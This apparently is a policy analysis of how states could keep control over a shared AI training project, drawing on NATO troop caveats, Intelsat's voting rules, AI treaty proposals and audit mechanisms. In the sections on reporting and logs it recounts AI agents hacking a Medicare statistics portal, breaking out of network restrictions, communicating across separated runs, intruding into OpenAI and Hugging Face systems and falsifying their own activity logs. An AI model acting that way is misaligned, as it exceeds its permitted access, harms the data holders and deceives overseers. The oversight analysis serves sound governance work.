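Caveats had a much less welcome effect in Meymana, a city in north-western Afghanistan, where the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) had a small Norwegian team working on security and reconstruction. In the spring of 2006, a misunderstanding about an aid organisation's activities in the region led to a riot. The attackers outgunned the Norwegians, who called for help.

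ISAF could not send the nearest troops because their governments barred them from leaving their assigned areas. The most important of these contingents was German. The British, who were busy moving into Helmand Province in the south, eventually sent an emergency force. A senior American general with direct knowledge of the episode told Auerswald and Saideman that "it was a near thing".

German officials described their restrictions differently. In interviews in Berlin in 2009 about German policy in general, not Meymana in particular, they said that NATO commanders had never asked German troops to come to an ally's aid and that the defence minister could have agreed to such a request. Officials from allied countries disputed this account.

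Both sides could be partly right. A commander who knows that a contingent may not leave its sector has little reason to spend time asking, particularly while troops are under attack. So an exception that needs a minister's approval is useful only if the commander knows about it and can get an answer quickly.

This case matters for AI coalitions because governments write restrictions with ordinary conditions in mind. If state C allowed its data centre to be used only for the joint training run, the rule might stop the operator from using it to investigate a dangerous fault in the finished model. C could avoid this by writing an emergency exception into the rule and naming an official who can approve its use at any hour.

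### Which governments impose caveats

The most detailed evidence on caveats comes from Afghanistan. In *Comparing Caveats*, Saideman and Auerswald tried to explain why some governments restricted their troops there much more than others. They focused on Canada, France and Germany between 2003 and 2009 and drew on about 85 interviews with senior officials and officers. Their later book draws on more than 250 interviews.

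In 2006 and 2008, two senior NATO generals put the number of known restrictions on NATO's commanders at between 50 and 80. Nobody knows how many unwritten restrictions there were.

The article also compares the 16 countries with at least 500 soldiers in Afghanistan in December 2009. It rates their caveats from loose to tight, mainly by whether troops could leave their area and take part in offensive operations.

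| Type of government | Loose | Medium | Tight | Medium, later loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition for at least part of the period | Denmark | Netherlands, Norway, Sweden | Belgium, Germany, Italy, Turkey | None |
| Presidential, single-party or minority | Poland, United Kingdom, United States | Australia | Romania, Spain | Canada, France |

Seven of the eight countries with coalition governments had significant caveats. Saideman and Auerswald attribute this to bargaining between the governing parties. Parties that doubt the mission demand conditions before they agree to send troops, and the more enthusiastic parties accept them to keep the government together. The caveats are then hard to remove because several parties have to consent.

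Germany fits this explanation well. Its troops had to stay mostly in the north, and until 2009 they could not take part in offensive operations. The rules made it harder to train the Afghan army, because German advisers stayed behind when the battalions they were training left for other regions. In April 2009, after attacks on German troops increased, the defence minister relaxed some limits. Members of the Bundestag's defence committee were surprised to learn of this in July.

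Elsewhere the outcome depended more on individuals. Canada loosened its rules after General Rick Hillier became head of its armed forces in 2005. Tight restrictions on earlier missions had frustrated him, while his predecessor favoured them because Canadian soldiers had beaten a prisoner to death in Somalia in 1993. French troops moved into more dangerous areas after Nicolas Sarkozy succeeded Jacques Chirac as president in 2007.

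Saideman and Auerswald also tested simpler explanations, but neither terrorist attacks at home nor public opinion predicted the caveats well. Only 21 per cent of Poles supported the mission on average, yet Polish troops had few restrictions. Support in Turkey was similar, at 18 per cent, but Turkish troops were tightly restricted.

Coalition governments probably do impose more caveats, but the pattern is weaker than it first appears, and 16 countries are too few to show how large the difference is. Turkey had a coalition government only until 2002, before the period the article covers, and the book discusses it alongside countries with single-party governments. Moving Turkey out of the coalition group leaves six of seven coalition governments with significant caveats, but it also makes the other group more restrictive. The ratings are also uncertain, because many governments keep their rules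 secret, and Romania's caveats are rated tight in the article but medium in a table in the book.

The article did not examine how governments supervised their troops or whether officers went beyond their instructions. It also left out special forces because public information was lacking, which Saideman and Auerswald call a significant omission. France, for example, kept its regular troops in relatively safe Kabul for several years while a small special-forces unit fought near the Pakistani border, so it seemed more cautious than it was if judged only by its regular troops.

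The finding matters for AI because several countries that might join a project, including Germany and the Netherlands, usually have coalition governments. A lead state should expect these governments to set conditions that are hard to renegotiate later. It would do better to ask for the conditions before it designs the project than to assume it can bargain them down afterwards.

### What caveats cost

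NATO's commanders complained about caveats, which General John Craddock, then Supreme Allied Commander Europe, said "increase the risk to every service member deployed in Afghanistan". ISAF had few troops for the size of its task, so every contingent that was not allowed to move or attack left more work for the others.

Caveats also caused resentment because some countries suffered much heavier losses than others. By the end of 2009, Canada had lost 138 soldiers in action and had a contingent of 2,830, while Germany had lost 29 and had a contingent of 4,245. Relative to contingent size, Canada's losses were about seven times as high. Caveats were only one reason for the gap, but they helped to keep German troops in a quieter region. Some officers called contingents "rations-consumers" if they used space and supplies but contributed little.

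Countries that restricted the use of their troops also seemed to lose influence. In the interviews, Canada seemed to have more influence in the mission than Germany, despite its smaller contingent, because its troops were willing to do what ISAF asked. A state contributing to an AI project might likewise lose influence if it reserves the right to refuse many uses of its chips, because the operator would have good reason to plan around it and consult it less.

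These complaints show how caveats looked to the people who had to work around them, but not how much damage the caveats did. More than 30 of the article's interviews were with Canadians, who had come to operate with few restrictions, and 15 were with Germans. The effects of caveats are also hard to separate from those of troop and helicopter shortages.

The argument for caveats is that commanders would have had fewer troops without them. Auerswald and Saideman argue in *NATO at War* that countries will not hand over soldiers without some influence over how others use them. This is convincing for Germany. The Bundestag had to approve every deployment, and governments drafted the mandates to win the broadest possible support, so an unrestricted German force was probably never available.

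The argument does not justify every caveat. Canada and France removed important caveats and stayed in the mission, so those caveats either had never been a condition of taking part or had stopped being one. A coalition could therefore accept its members' caveats at the start and review them after a year or two.

### Why these vetoes worked

National vetoes worked in NATO because each state's own officers directly commanded its troops. Clark could move British soldiers only through Jackson, who could block an order simply by not acting on it. Jackson's government would decide whether to back him or punish him.

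Sharing a nationality with the troops did not give a NATO commander more control over them. When Hillier, a Canadian, commanded all of ISAF in 2004, he had little influence over Canada's contingent because a Canadian colonel commanded it under strict national caveats. Hillier had to call Ottawa to overrule the colonel. He nicknamed the unit "CAN'T BATs", a pun on NATO's abbreviation for a Canadian battalion, and often used troops from more flexible countries instead.

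National command protects a state only if its officers obey. Roger Housen, a Belgian colonel, collected heavy weapons from Afghan factions, which took him to the dangerous Panjshir Valley. Belgium's caveats confined its troops to ISAF headquarters and Kabul's airport, and no other country would provide guards. Belgium's defence minister refused to make an exception, but Housen took Belgian troops anyway. His superiors had no procedure for monitoring him and would have found out only if someone had died.

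Belgium had a clear rule and full legal authority, but it failed the first test of control because it could not find out what its own officer was doing. Supervision would be even harder in an AI project, because the people using a state's chips may work for a foreign company in another country.

A shared training run also has no national officer between the operator and the chips. The operator can send work over a network to every site, and the chips will run it whether or not the local government approves. B would have something like Jackson's power only if its own staff ran its data centre and could refuse a job before it started. The staff would also have to recognise a job they ought to refuse, which is harder with a new batch of training data than with an order to block a runway.

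Because the operator keeps the model weights when a state withdraws its chips, the state would have to use its veto much earlier in an AI project than in a military operation, where it can wait until the last moment.

### Sharing senior posts

States can also seek influence by filling senior positions in the coalition. In February 2026 NATO's members agreed to redistribute several commands. The United States is to hand the joint force command in Norfolk, Virginia, to Britain and the one in Naples to Italy. Germany and Poland will take turns leading the third, in Brunssum in the Netherlands. These headquarters plan and conduct operations in their regions, so Europeans will hold more of the posts that matter in a crisis.

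However, an American general still holds the top post, SACEUR. The United States will also lead the land, air and maritime commands, taking over the maritime command from Britain.

SACEUR decides which commanders exercise authority in an operation, although the Council must approve the arrangements. He can also take back authority he has delegated. An Italian commander in Naples will know more about NATO's plans and have more chances to shape them, but an American superior will be able to overrule him on operational matters. Italy's firmest protection will still be its command over Italian troops.

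The power to dismiss the commander of a multinational force usually stays with the commander's own government. During the Korean War, General Douglas MacArthur commanded both the United Nations and American forces. He repeatedly undermined President Truman's strategy in public, and Truman replaced him, which did Truman considerable political damage. Other countries with troops in Korea could complain about MacArthur, but they could not have removed him on their own.

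The lead state in an AI project could make a similar offer, putting an official from C in charge of safety testing while keeping the director's post for itself. C would see worrying results early and could argue for a pause, but it could not impose one if the director could overrule its official. Before accepting the post, C should therefore ask for a rule that certain test results stop the run until the members have voted.

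## Voting rights and decisions the operator cannot take alone

A state that wants to change how the operator uses everyone's chips, rather than just withhold its own, needs a vote in joint decisions. How much influence that vote gives it depends on how the members count votes and which questions they vote on.

### How shares become influence

Under *weighted voting*, members that contribute more have more votes. If the invented coalition counted only chips, A would have 60 votes, B 25 and C 15, while D and E would have none. A would win every simple-majority vote, even if B and C both opposed it.

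Partners in this position usually ask for *reserved decisions*, which the operator and the lead state cannot take without other members. These normally need a larger majority. If the coalition sets that majority at 70 votes, A needs the support of either B or C, and B and C together hold a *blocking share*, meaning enough votes to stop a decision.

A member's influence depends heavily on the exact threshold. At a threshold of 80 votes, A and B can pass anything with their combined 85, but A and C fall short with 75, so B has a veto and C has no influence. At a threshold of 90, A needs both B and C, so C also has a veto, with the same 15 votes.

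The members also have to agree how many votes a contribution is worth. Intelsat based votes on telephone traffic. Forethought notes that Intelsat's formula also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. In an AI coalition, E would want votes for all the chips that nobody could make without its equipment, and A would probably offer votes only for what the equipment costs.

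### Intelsat's rules of 1964

COMSAT, the American company that managed Intelsat, answered to a committee of the members. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists the 19 original members and their votes, which matched their shares of the cost:

| Member or group | Votes |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
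| United Kingdom | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| Germany | 6.1 |
| Twelve other European states | 9.9 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 |

The committee had to try for unanimity. If it failed, a majority of the votes cast settled ordinary questions, so the United States could settle them alone. Fourteen kinds of decision needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had, or 73.5 in all. They covered:

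- the type of satellite system, technical standards for ground stations, and launches;
- budgets, adjustments to the accounts, charges to users, extra contributions, contracts above $500,000, and COMSAT's pay;
- new members' shares, the terms for joining late, and the terms for leaving;
- amendments to the operating agreement, and the committee's own procedures.

The United States could block any of these, because the other members had only 39 votes between them. To pass one, it needed 12.5 of those 39. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5, so it also needed support from Europe. Britain and either France or Germany had enough votes, but France and Germany together had only 12.2.

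A united Europe could therefore block a reserved decision. But if the three non-European allies backed Washington, European members with four votes between them could get the decision passed by siding with it. Britain, France or Germany could each do this alone. Only votes in favour counted, so abstaining or staying away had the same effect as voting no.

The treaty also included a rule for breaking deadlocks. After 60 days without agreement, the United States needed only 8.5 votes beyond its own to choose the satellites for the first global system. The same rule applied to budgets, contracts and launches in the first two phases of the programme.

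Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly the 8.5 votes the United States needed to outvote a united Europe. According to Forethought, the United States had insisted on bringing the three countries into the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe. If any one of them sided with the Europeans, the decision failed. Britain could not replace the three, because it had only 8.4 votes.

Forethought concludes that the lower threshold prevented Europe from permanently blocking anything on these subjects. But under the treaty text, the lower threshold applied only to the early phases, so a united Europe could keep blocking a budget for later improvements or a change in what users paid.

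Europe's position was also likely to weaken as Intelsat grew. New members could take up to 17 per cent of the votes, and the original members' shares would shrink in proportion. The cap kept the United States just above half. Forethought gives its minimum as 50.5 per cent, and the treaty's figures work out at 50.6. (Forethought also gives the starting share as 60.1 per cent instead of 61, but on that figure the United States could have dropped to 49.9.)

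If the newcomers had all had seats on the committee, their 17 votes would have been more than the 12.5 that the United States needed. The United States could then have passed a reserved decision even if every original partner objected. A state that negotiates a blocking share at the start therefore needs to know what happens to that share when others join.

### Why most decisions were unanimous

Forethought reports that most of the committee's decisions were unanimous. This could mean that the allies had real influence. COMSAT and the American government knew which proposals needed 12.5 extra votes, and they had good reason to change a proposal before the meeting rather than lose a vote on it. The allies would then have got much of what they wanted without using their blocking share.

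The same record could also mean that the allies gave in. They could not win an ordinary vote, and on the most urgent reserved decisions the Europeans might gain only a 60-day delay. COMSAT also prepared the budgets and recommended the type of satellite, so the committee was usually reacting to the operator's plans. The law journal article *International Satellite Communications and the Law* describes COMSAT as the dominant participant in the negotiations that produced these rules.

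Abbott Washburn, who took part in the later talks on replacing Intelsat's interim agreements, told the COMSAT History Project that Intelsat had been "very much a creature of the United States" for about six years. He was describing the organisation as a whole rather than how it voted.

The members may also have had little to fight about, since they all wanted working satellites and cheaper calls. The treaty required the committee to seek agreement first.

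To tell which explanation is right, we would need a record of the proposals that COMSAT changed or dropped because an ally objected; a count of unanimous votes is not enough. The allies probably had some influence over reserved decisions, where their votes could change the outcome, and very little over the rest.

An AI coalition should not expect the same rules to produce as much agreement as they did in Intelsat's committee. Its members might disagree about whether to build a military model at all, and the committee never had to settle a dispute of that kind.

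### MacAskill's version for AI

In the Forethought proposal for an "Intelsat for AGI", MacAskill divides ownership of the project as follows:

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Eight other founding members | 15% |
| States in good standing | 10% |
| For sale in stages to other states, companies and individuals | 23% |

The other founders would be Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. States in good standing are those outside the project that agree not to train frontier models themselves.

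Votes are allocated by ownership share, so the United States could take most decisions alone. MacAskill accepts this because he thinks the United States would not join otherwise, and because it makes decisions faster. A major decision would need both two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members.

Requiring **two thirds of the votes** would only weakly protect the other founders. The United States would need 14.67 percentage points beyond its own 52. It would need nearly all of the other founders' 15 if it could turn only to them, but it could also seek support from the states that had bought the 23 per cent. A few rich governments in that group that depended on American chips could supply all the votes it needed. The other founders could then be outvoted even if they all objected, as the original partners could be in an enlarged Intelsat.

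Companies make the problem worse. They may buy shares but not vote, and the proposal leaves unclear whether their shares still count towards the total. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the members left those shares out of the total, the remaining 77 per cent would carry all the votes. The United States, with 52 per cent of the shares, would then hold 67.5 per cent of the votes and could pass a major decision alone.

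The 10 per cent for states in good standing might not carry votes either. The draft treaty attached to the proposal lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and these states are not members. The table shows what the United States would need in each case.

| Shares that count | American share of the vote | Extra support needed for two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 points | 52% | 14.67 points |
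| 77 points, without the companies | 67.5% | None |
| 67 points, also without states in good standing | 77.6% | None |

Companies would not have to buy everything on offer for the United States to reach two thirds. They would need to hold 22 points, or only 12 if states in good standing had no votes.

The opposite problem appears if the members count non-voting shares in the total. Suppose again that companies have bought all 23 points and that states in good standing cannot vote. The United States would still need 14.67 more points, and only the other founders' 15 would be available. Any founder with more than a third of a point could then block a major decision. Because the proposal does not specify whether non-voting shares count, the two-thirds rule could give the partners no protection or give almost every one of them a veto.

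Requiring **two thirds of the founders** to agree is a much stronger protection, because nobody can buy or dilute a founder's vote. There are nine founders, so six must agree and any four can block a decision. MacAskill includes the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany for their role in the chip supply chain, and these four could together block a decision. So could Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Even if all four of those allies supported the United States, it would still need one of the chip states.

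However, this second test appears only in the main text of the proposal. The draft treaty requires two thirds of the votes and doesn't mention the founders. MacAskill describes the note as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong, so the omission may be an oversight. It would still seriously harm an ally that signed the treaty as drafted.

Intelsat is a precedent for counting members as well as shares. After its committee recommended an amendment to the operating agreement, two thirds of the members had to approve it, with each member counted once. No amendment could make a member pay more without that member's consent.

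### What the list of major decisions leaves out

In MacAskill's plan, anything that is not a major decision belongs to the United States, so the list matters at least as much as the threshold. The draft treaty names nine major decisions:

- which company or companies develop the AI;
- limits on the written principles that the AI must follow, for example to stop it being loyal to a single country;
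- when to deploy a model;
- when to release a model's weights;
- whether to give a company the intellectual property;
- whether to turn away a state or company that wants to join;
- whether a non-member is in good standing;
- changes to the treaty;
- enforcement of the project's rules.

These cover much of what happens to a finished model. The list omits budgets, which Intelsat did reserve, and the size of the next training run. It is also unclear whether "deploy" includes running the model inside the project. If it does not, an operator could gain a great deal by using a new model to design the next one before anyone voted on a release.

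The list also does not mention starting, continuing or pausing a run. The draft does require a "responsible scaling policy", which sets out the safety measures a developer must have in place before it builds more capable models. Two thirds of the votes would have to approve it. The partners could use that vote to insist that certain test results stop a run automatically. But the draft does not specify whether training would have to wait if they failed to agree on a policy.

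Adding "pausing a run" to the list of major decisions would make the partners' position worse. The United States can order a pause alone under the ordinary rule. A major decision needs American support, because the other owners hold only 48 per cent, and it needs other members' support as well. The change would therefore require the United States to get its partners' agreement before pausing a run, while the partners still could not pause one without American support.

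They should ask instead for a vote on *continuing*. Suppose the operator needed approval at day 30 and day 60 of a 100-day run, and this counted as a major decision with both tests. If four founders refused, the operator would have to stop the run, whereas the same split in a vote on stopping would let it continue.

Similarly, if dismissing the operator requires a major decision, the United States can keep it in place. If the contract instead expires and renewing it requires a major decision, four founders can refuse to renew it.

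### A veto for each member

Some designs give each member of the governing body a veto instead of using weighted voting. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose this for a treaty that would stop states from building AI far more capable than people. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers such AI a threat to human survival.

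An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The Council could adopt a new policy only by consensus. A technical body would handle daily work, such as tracking chips and updating the limits on training, but any Council member could veto its decisions.

The treaty would ban very large training runs. Medium-sized ones would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre, and either could refuse. The technical body could also order a pause if it saw worrying behaviour during a run.

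This gives a Council member much more power before a run than during it. One inspector can prevent training from starting. Once training is under way, the technical body can stop it, but the veto seems to cover the body's pause orders too. If so, a government that wanted its own run to continue could veto the pause.

Consensus suits this treaty because a deadlock normally leaves the ban in place, which is what Scher and colleagues want. It works less well for appointing the head of the technical body and adopting its budget, which the Council also does by consensus. A dispute between the United States and China could therefore leave the inspectors without a director or money.

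The director could change certain limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. This allows a quick response without letting the technical body make permanent policy.

Most countries would have no veto under this plan. The Council could invite some of them to its debates and show them sensitive information, but they could not vote. Scher and colleagues want to limit how many governments must approve each change so that the agreement can adapt quickly. They expect that other powerful states might negotiate their way onto the Council, and each new member would add another veto.

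A joint training project would have to be more careful with individual vetoes, because its members want to build something. If every member had to approve each stage, one government could threaten to stop the run unless it got cheaper access or a larger share of the profits. The operator might give in even if nobody else thought the demand was fair.

### What each rule costs in deadlock

The table applies the main rules to the invented coalition, with votes based on chips.

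| Rule for a reserved decision | Support that A needs | Who can block A |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of votes | None | Nobody |
| Intelsat's 12.5 extra votes | B or C | B and C together |
| Two thirds of votes and two thirds of members | Three of the other four members | Any two of the other four |
| A veto for each member | All the others | Any one of them |

*A simple majority* never produces a deadlock here, so it suits decisions that come up every week. It also makes a lead state more willing to join. But if it applied to everything, A's partners could only give advice.

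*Extra votes* on Intelsat's model protect large contributors without giving any one of them a veto. However, A can choose its partner. It could offer C better access to the model in return for C's vote and ignore B, even though B contributed more chips.

*Counting members as well as votes* is the only rule short of individual vetoes that gives D and E any power. That seems fair to a state whose money or equipment made the project possible, but B and C might object that two states with no chips in the run could hold it up. MacAskill's plan has the same feature, because the eight smaller founders own 15 per cent between them and four with average holdings could block a decision with 7.5 per cent of the shares.

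*Individual vetoes* protect every member equally, but the risk of deadlock rises quickly with the number of members. Suppose each of MacAskill's nine founders had a 10 per cent chance of objecting to a decision, independently of the others. If each had a veto, at least one would block 61 per cent of decisions. If the United States had a veto and any four of the others could block together, only about 10 per cent of decisions would be blocked, nearly all of them because the United States objected. Real governments influence each other, so the figures would differ, but the gap would probably remain large.

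Deadlock is expensive when it leaves chips idle. The invented coalition would lose about $13 million a day, based on the earlier estimate of what its pool could earn. A 60-day wait like Intelsat's would cost nearly $800 million and take up more than half of its planned 100-day run. Intelsat had about three years to reach global coverage, so 60 days was roughly 5 per cent of its schedule. The same share of the coalition's run would be about five days.

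Pausing training is sometimes worth the idle chips. If tests suggest that the model could help someone build a biological weapon, the members should be willing to lose several days of computing to find out whether it can. A deadlock over whether to release the weights does even less harm, because the members can still release them later but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. It therefore makes sense to require broad agreement for a release and to use a faster procedure for decisions during training.

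For those decisions, the coalition could borrow from MIRI's emergency rule and let any member order a three-day pause, which only a joint vote could extend. Each pause would cost about $39 million. That is affordable if a government has found something alarming, but the coalition would have to limit how often each member could order one. Otherwise, one state could stop the run for good by ordering a new pause every three days.

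## Information, audit and the operator's contract

A vote at day 30 on whether to continue a training run gives the members little control if they do not know what happened in those 30 days. Suppose the operator in the invented coalition has used 5,000 of B's chips for two weeks to train a military version of the model and left this out of its progress report. B and C together could stop the run under most of the voting rules for reserved decisions, but they will vote to continue because nothing looks wrong.

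The operator's contract can give member states several ways to find out what the operator is doing, including reports, logs, and staff or auditors inside the project. It can also let them act on what they find by withholding money or letting the contract expire.

### Reporting duties

Reports are the easiest source of information to obtain, but they depend on the operator noticing a problem and disclosing it. An Australian case from 2026 gives some idea of how long each step can take.

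Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of messages that the government tabled in parliament.

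OpenAI's security team recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email the next afternoon. Australia's Prime Minister's office and AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

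| Delay | Length | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days | Closer monitoring of agents |
| From the record to the email | At least 29 days | A reporting deadline |
| From the email to the Prime Minister's office | 9 days | A named official on call |

The whole sequence took 92 days. If a breach had occurred on the first day of a 100-day training run, the members' leaders would have heard about it just before the run ended.

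A deadline for reporting known incidents would have addressed only the second delay. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had waited because it "wanted to understand more of the facts". He now thinks it is better to give notice with partial information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might never have become known without the email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since promised to notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly.

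Australia had no contract to enforce because it was a victim of the breach, not a partner in OpenAI's project. A contributing state could have a contract that requires the operator to send a first notice within 24 hours of a warning sign, even if nobody yet understands the sign, and a fuller account within a week. Each member would name an official to receive these notices at any hour. The operator should also have to report events other than security breaches, such as an alarming test result, a change in the training data, or a job that uses the chips for another purpose.

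Such an early deadline would produce many false alarms, and a ministry that receives ten a week may stop reading them. The early deadline is still probably better than letting the operator decide when it knows enough to report, because the operator has reasons to wait.

### Access to logs

Members can rely less on the operator's account if they can read the records behind it. The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, illustrates why members would want access to those records and why access might not be enough.

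*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings of a scientific panel set up by the UN. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions, communicated across runs that were meant to stay separate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July.

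METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated from outside. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the UN panel published its account on 21 September, about two months after OpenAI's audit. Investigations like these can establish what happened and help to prevent a repeat, but they come too late for a member to intervene.

Engineers who worked with these systems every day missed the May traffic, so the members of a coalition could have missed it too, even with the traffic in their logs. The agents also falsified their own activity logs, which is why Rosenbacke and colleagues want a separate monitoring system to record what an agent does. In the invented coalition, B could keep its own record of the traffic entering and leaving its data centre and compare it with the operator's.

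Reading logs on this scale also takes a lot of computing power. By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, with around 7,000 chips reserved for the job, nearly half as many as C contributes. A right to see the logs is of limited use unless the contract also sets aside chips for searching them.

### Outside auditors and embedded evaluators

Most governments do not have enough specialists to audit the operator themselves, so they would probably hire an auditor together. The nearest existing model is the embedded evaluator, an outside researcher who works inside an AI company. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give such evaluators the same access as employees.

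Anthropic began first, giving a team from METR "employee-like access" from October (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The six-person team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). It cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the internal design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risk, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

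OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers and whether any model tried to do so during internal use. The commentator thezvi welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that they fall short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised. OpenAI gives each assessor the material its evaluation needs, which is less than an employee can usually see.

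Both arrangements are too new to have produced much. But METR has published two reports on Anthropic from an earlier arrangement, which gave it internal data and staff interviews over about 11 weeks. It concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as a year before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

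Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the evidence was commercially sensitive and could help rivals go faster, but accepted that removing it made METR's work harder for others to check.

Comparing the public and private versions of another Anthropic report suggests how much readers of the public text can miss. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the company was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it called a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of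 catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Coalition members who had agreed to vote again once a model crossed such a threshold might have concluded from the public version that no vote was due. Their contract should therefore entitle them to the unredacted report. The operator may resist even this, because some members have AI companies of their own. France, for example, would have to persuade an American operator that nothing in the report would reach Mistral.

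The unredacted report should also cover models that the operator has no plans to release. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's assessment covered three such models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. They were behind much of the speed-up in Anthropic's AI development, and a state that looked only at public releases would not have known about them.

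**Who chooses and pays the auditor** matters too. Anthropic and OpenAI both select their own evaluators. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and refuses payment from AI companies, but accepts access to and free use of their models. An evaluator that needs a company's invitation to do its next study has some reason to stay on good terms with that company.

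Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that all participating laboratories pay into a fund that an independent body runs. A coalition could do the same from its common budget and let the members other than A choose the auditor. This would also spread the cost of supervision among the members.

The size of the audit team is another limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, who follow procedures developed over decades. Employee-level access also gives six people more documents than they can read, so a good deal will go unexamined.

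More auditors would not help with every question. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. She thinks the science does not yet justify talk of "auditing" and "verifying" safety.

Her point applies less to what a contributing state most needs to know, such as whether the operator trained a second model on B's chips or made an extra copy of the weights. These questions are about people's conduct, and an auditor can look for the answers in job records and access lists. A coalition can reasonably expect firm answers to them, but it should treat an auditor's view on whether the model itself is safe as an informed opinion.

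### Seconded staff

A contributing state can also send its own engineers to work for the operator. They could learn of plans early and explain technical reports to their government.

For this to work, the contract has to let C's engineers report privately to their ministry. Apollo may not publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A similar limit on publication would do a government little harm. But if the operator applied it to private reports as well, the engineers could tell their ministry only what the operator had already agreed to confirm.

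C should also keep paying its engineers and guarantee them a job when they return, because an engineer who depends on the operator for promotion may hesitate to report it. But seconded staff usually see only the part of the project they work on, so even an engineer with these protections might know nothing about a military version of the model if she works in the data team.

### A register of decisions

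Logs contain millions of entries about what machines did, but may not show who decided it or whether anyone objected. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register in which the operator records each important decision *before* acting on it. An entry would contain five things:

- who supplied the evidence;
- who challenged the decision beforehand, and what they said;
- who made it;
- whether anyone could still stop or reverse it;
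- what happened afterwards, which the operator adds later.

If the operator in the invented coalition wanted to train a copy of the model on military data on day 40, it would have to record who approved it, any objection from the safety team, and the reason for overriding that objection. The members' supervisor could read the entry while there was still time to call a vote. Under the proposal, the public would see only a summary, and only the supervisor would see objectors' names, so that junior staff could speak up without being punished.

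The register has to cover decisions made well before a release, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. Otherwise the members would learn of a planned release only after earlier choices had made it very hard to refuse. Each AI agent would also have an entry, with a named owner, a one-line purpose, no more permissions than that purpose requires, and an expiry date.

Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most useful figure in such a register is the number of decisions that changed after a challenge. The record of Intelsat's unanimous votes lacks this kind of evidence.

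They also want operators to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. A coalition could use these figures to set the dates of its votes. If outsiders need three weeks to test a saved copy of the weights, members voting on day 30 are judging the model as it was on day nine. An 11-week study like METR's would take up more than three quarters of the run.

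The evidence for the proposal is mostly analogy. The paper collects fifty older mechanisms, from flight recorders to bank supervision, but Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that these were built for slower technologies and sometimes failed. Three of the four researchers disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions. An operator could define "important" narrowly, or record an objection only after it had acted. Even so, a register costs little compared with a training run, and a false entry would give the members clear grounds to dismiss someone.

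### Would more access make theft easier?

Operators object that every additional person with access gives a thief another way to reach the model weights. If four partner states each sent a team the size of METR's, 24 more people would have access, and a thief could target their laptops, passwords and offices at home.

Attackers do target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that thieves stole one of its access keys in March and used it to run up charges on publicly available models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it regards both incidents as near misses and has since spent more on security.

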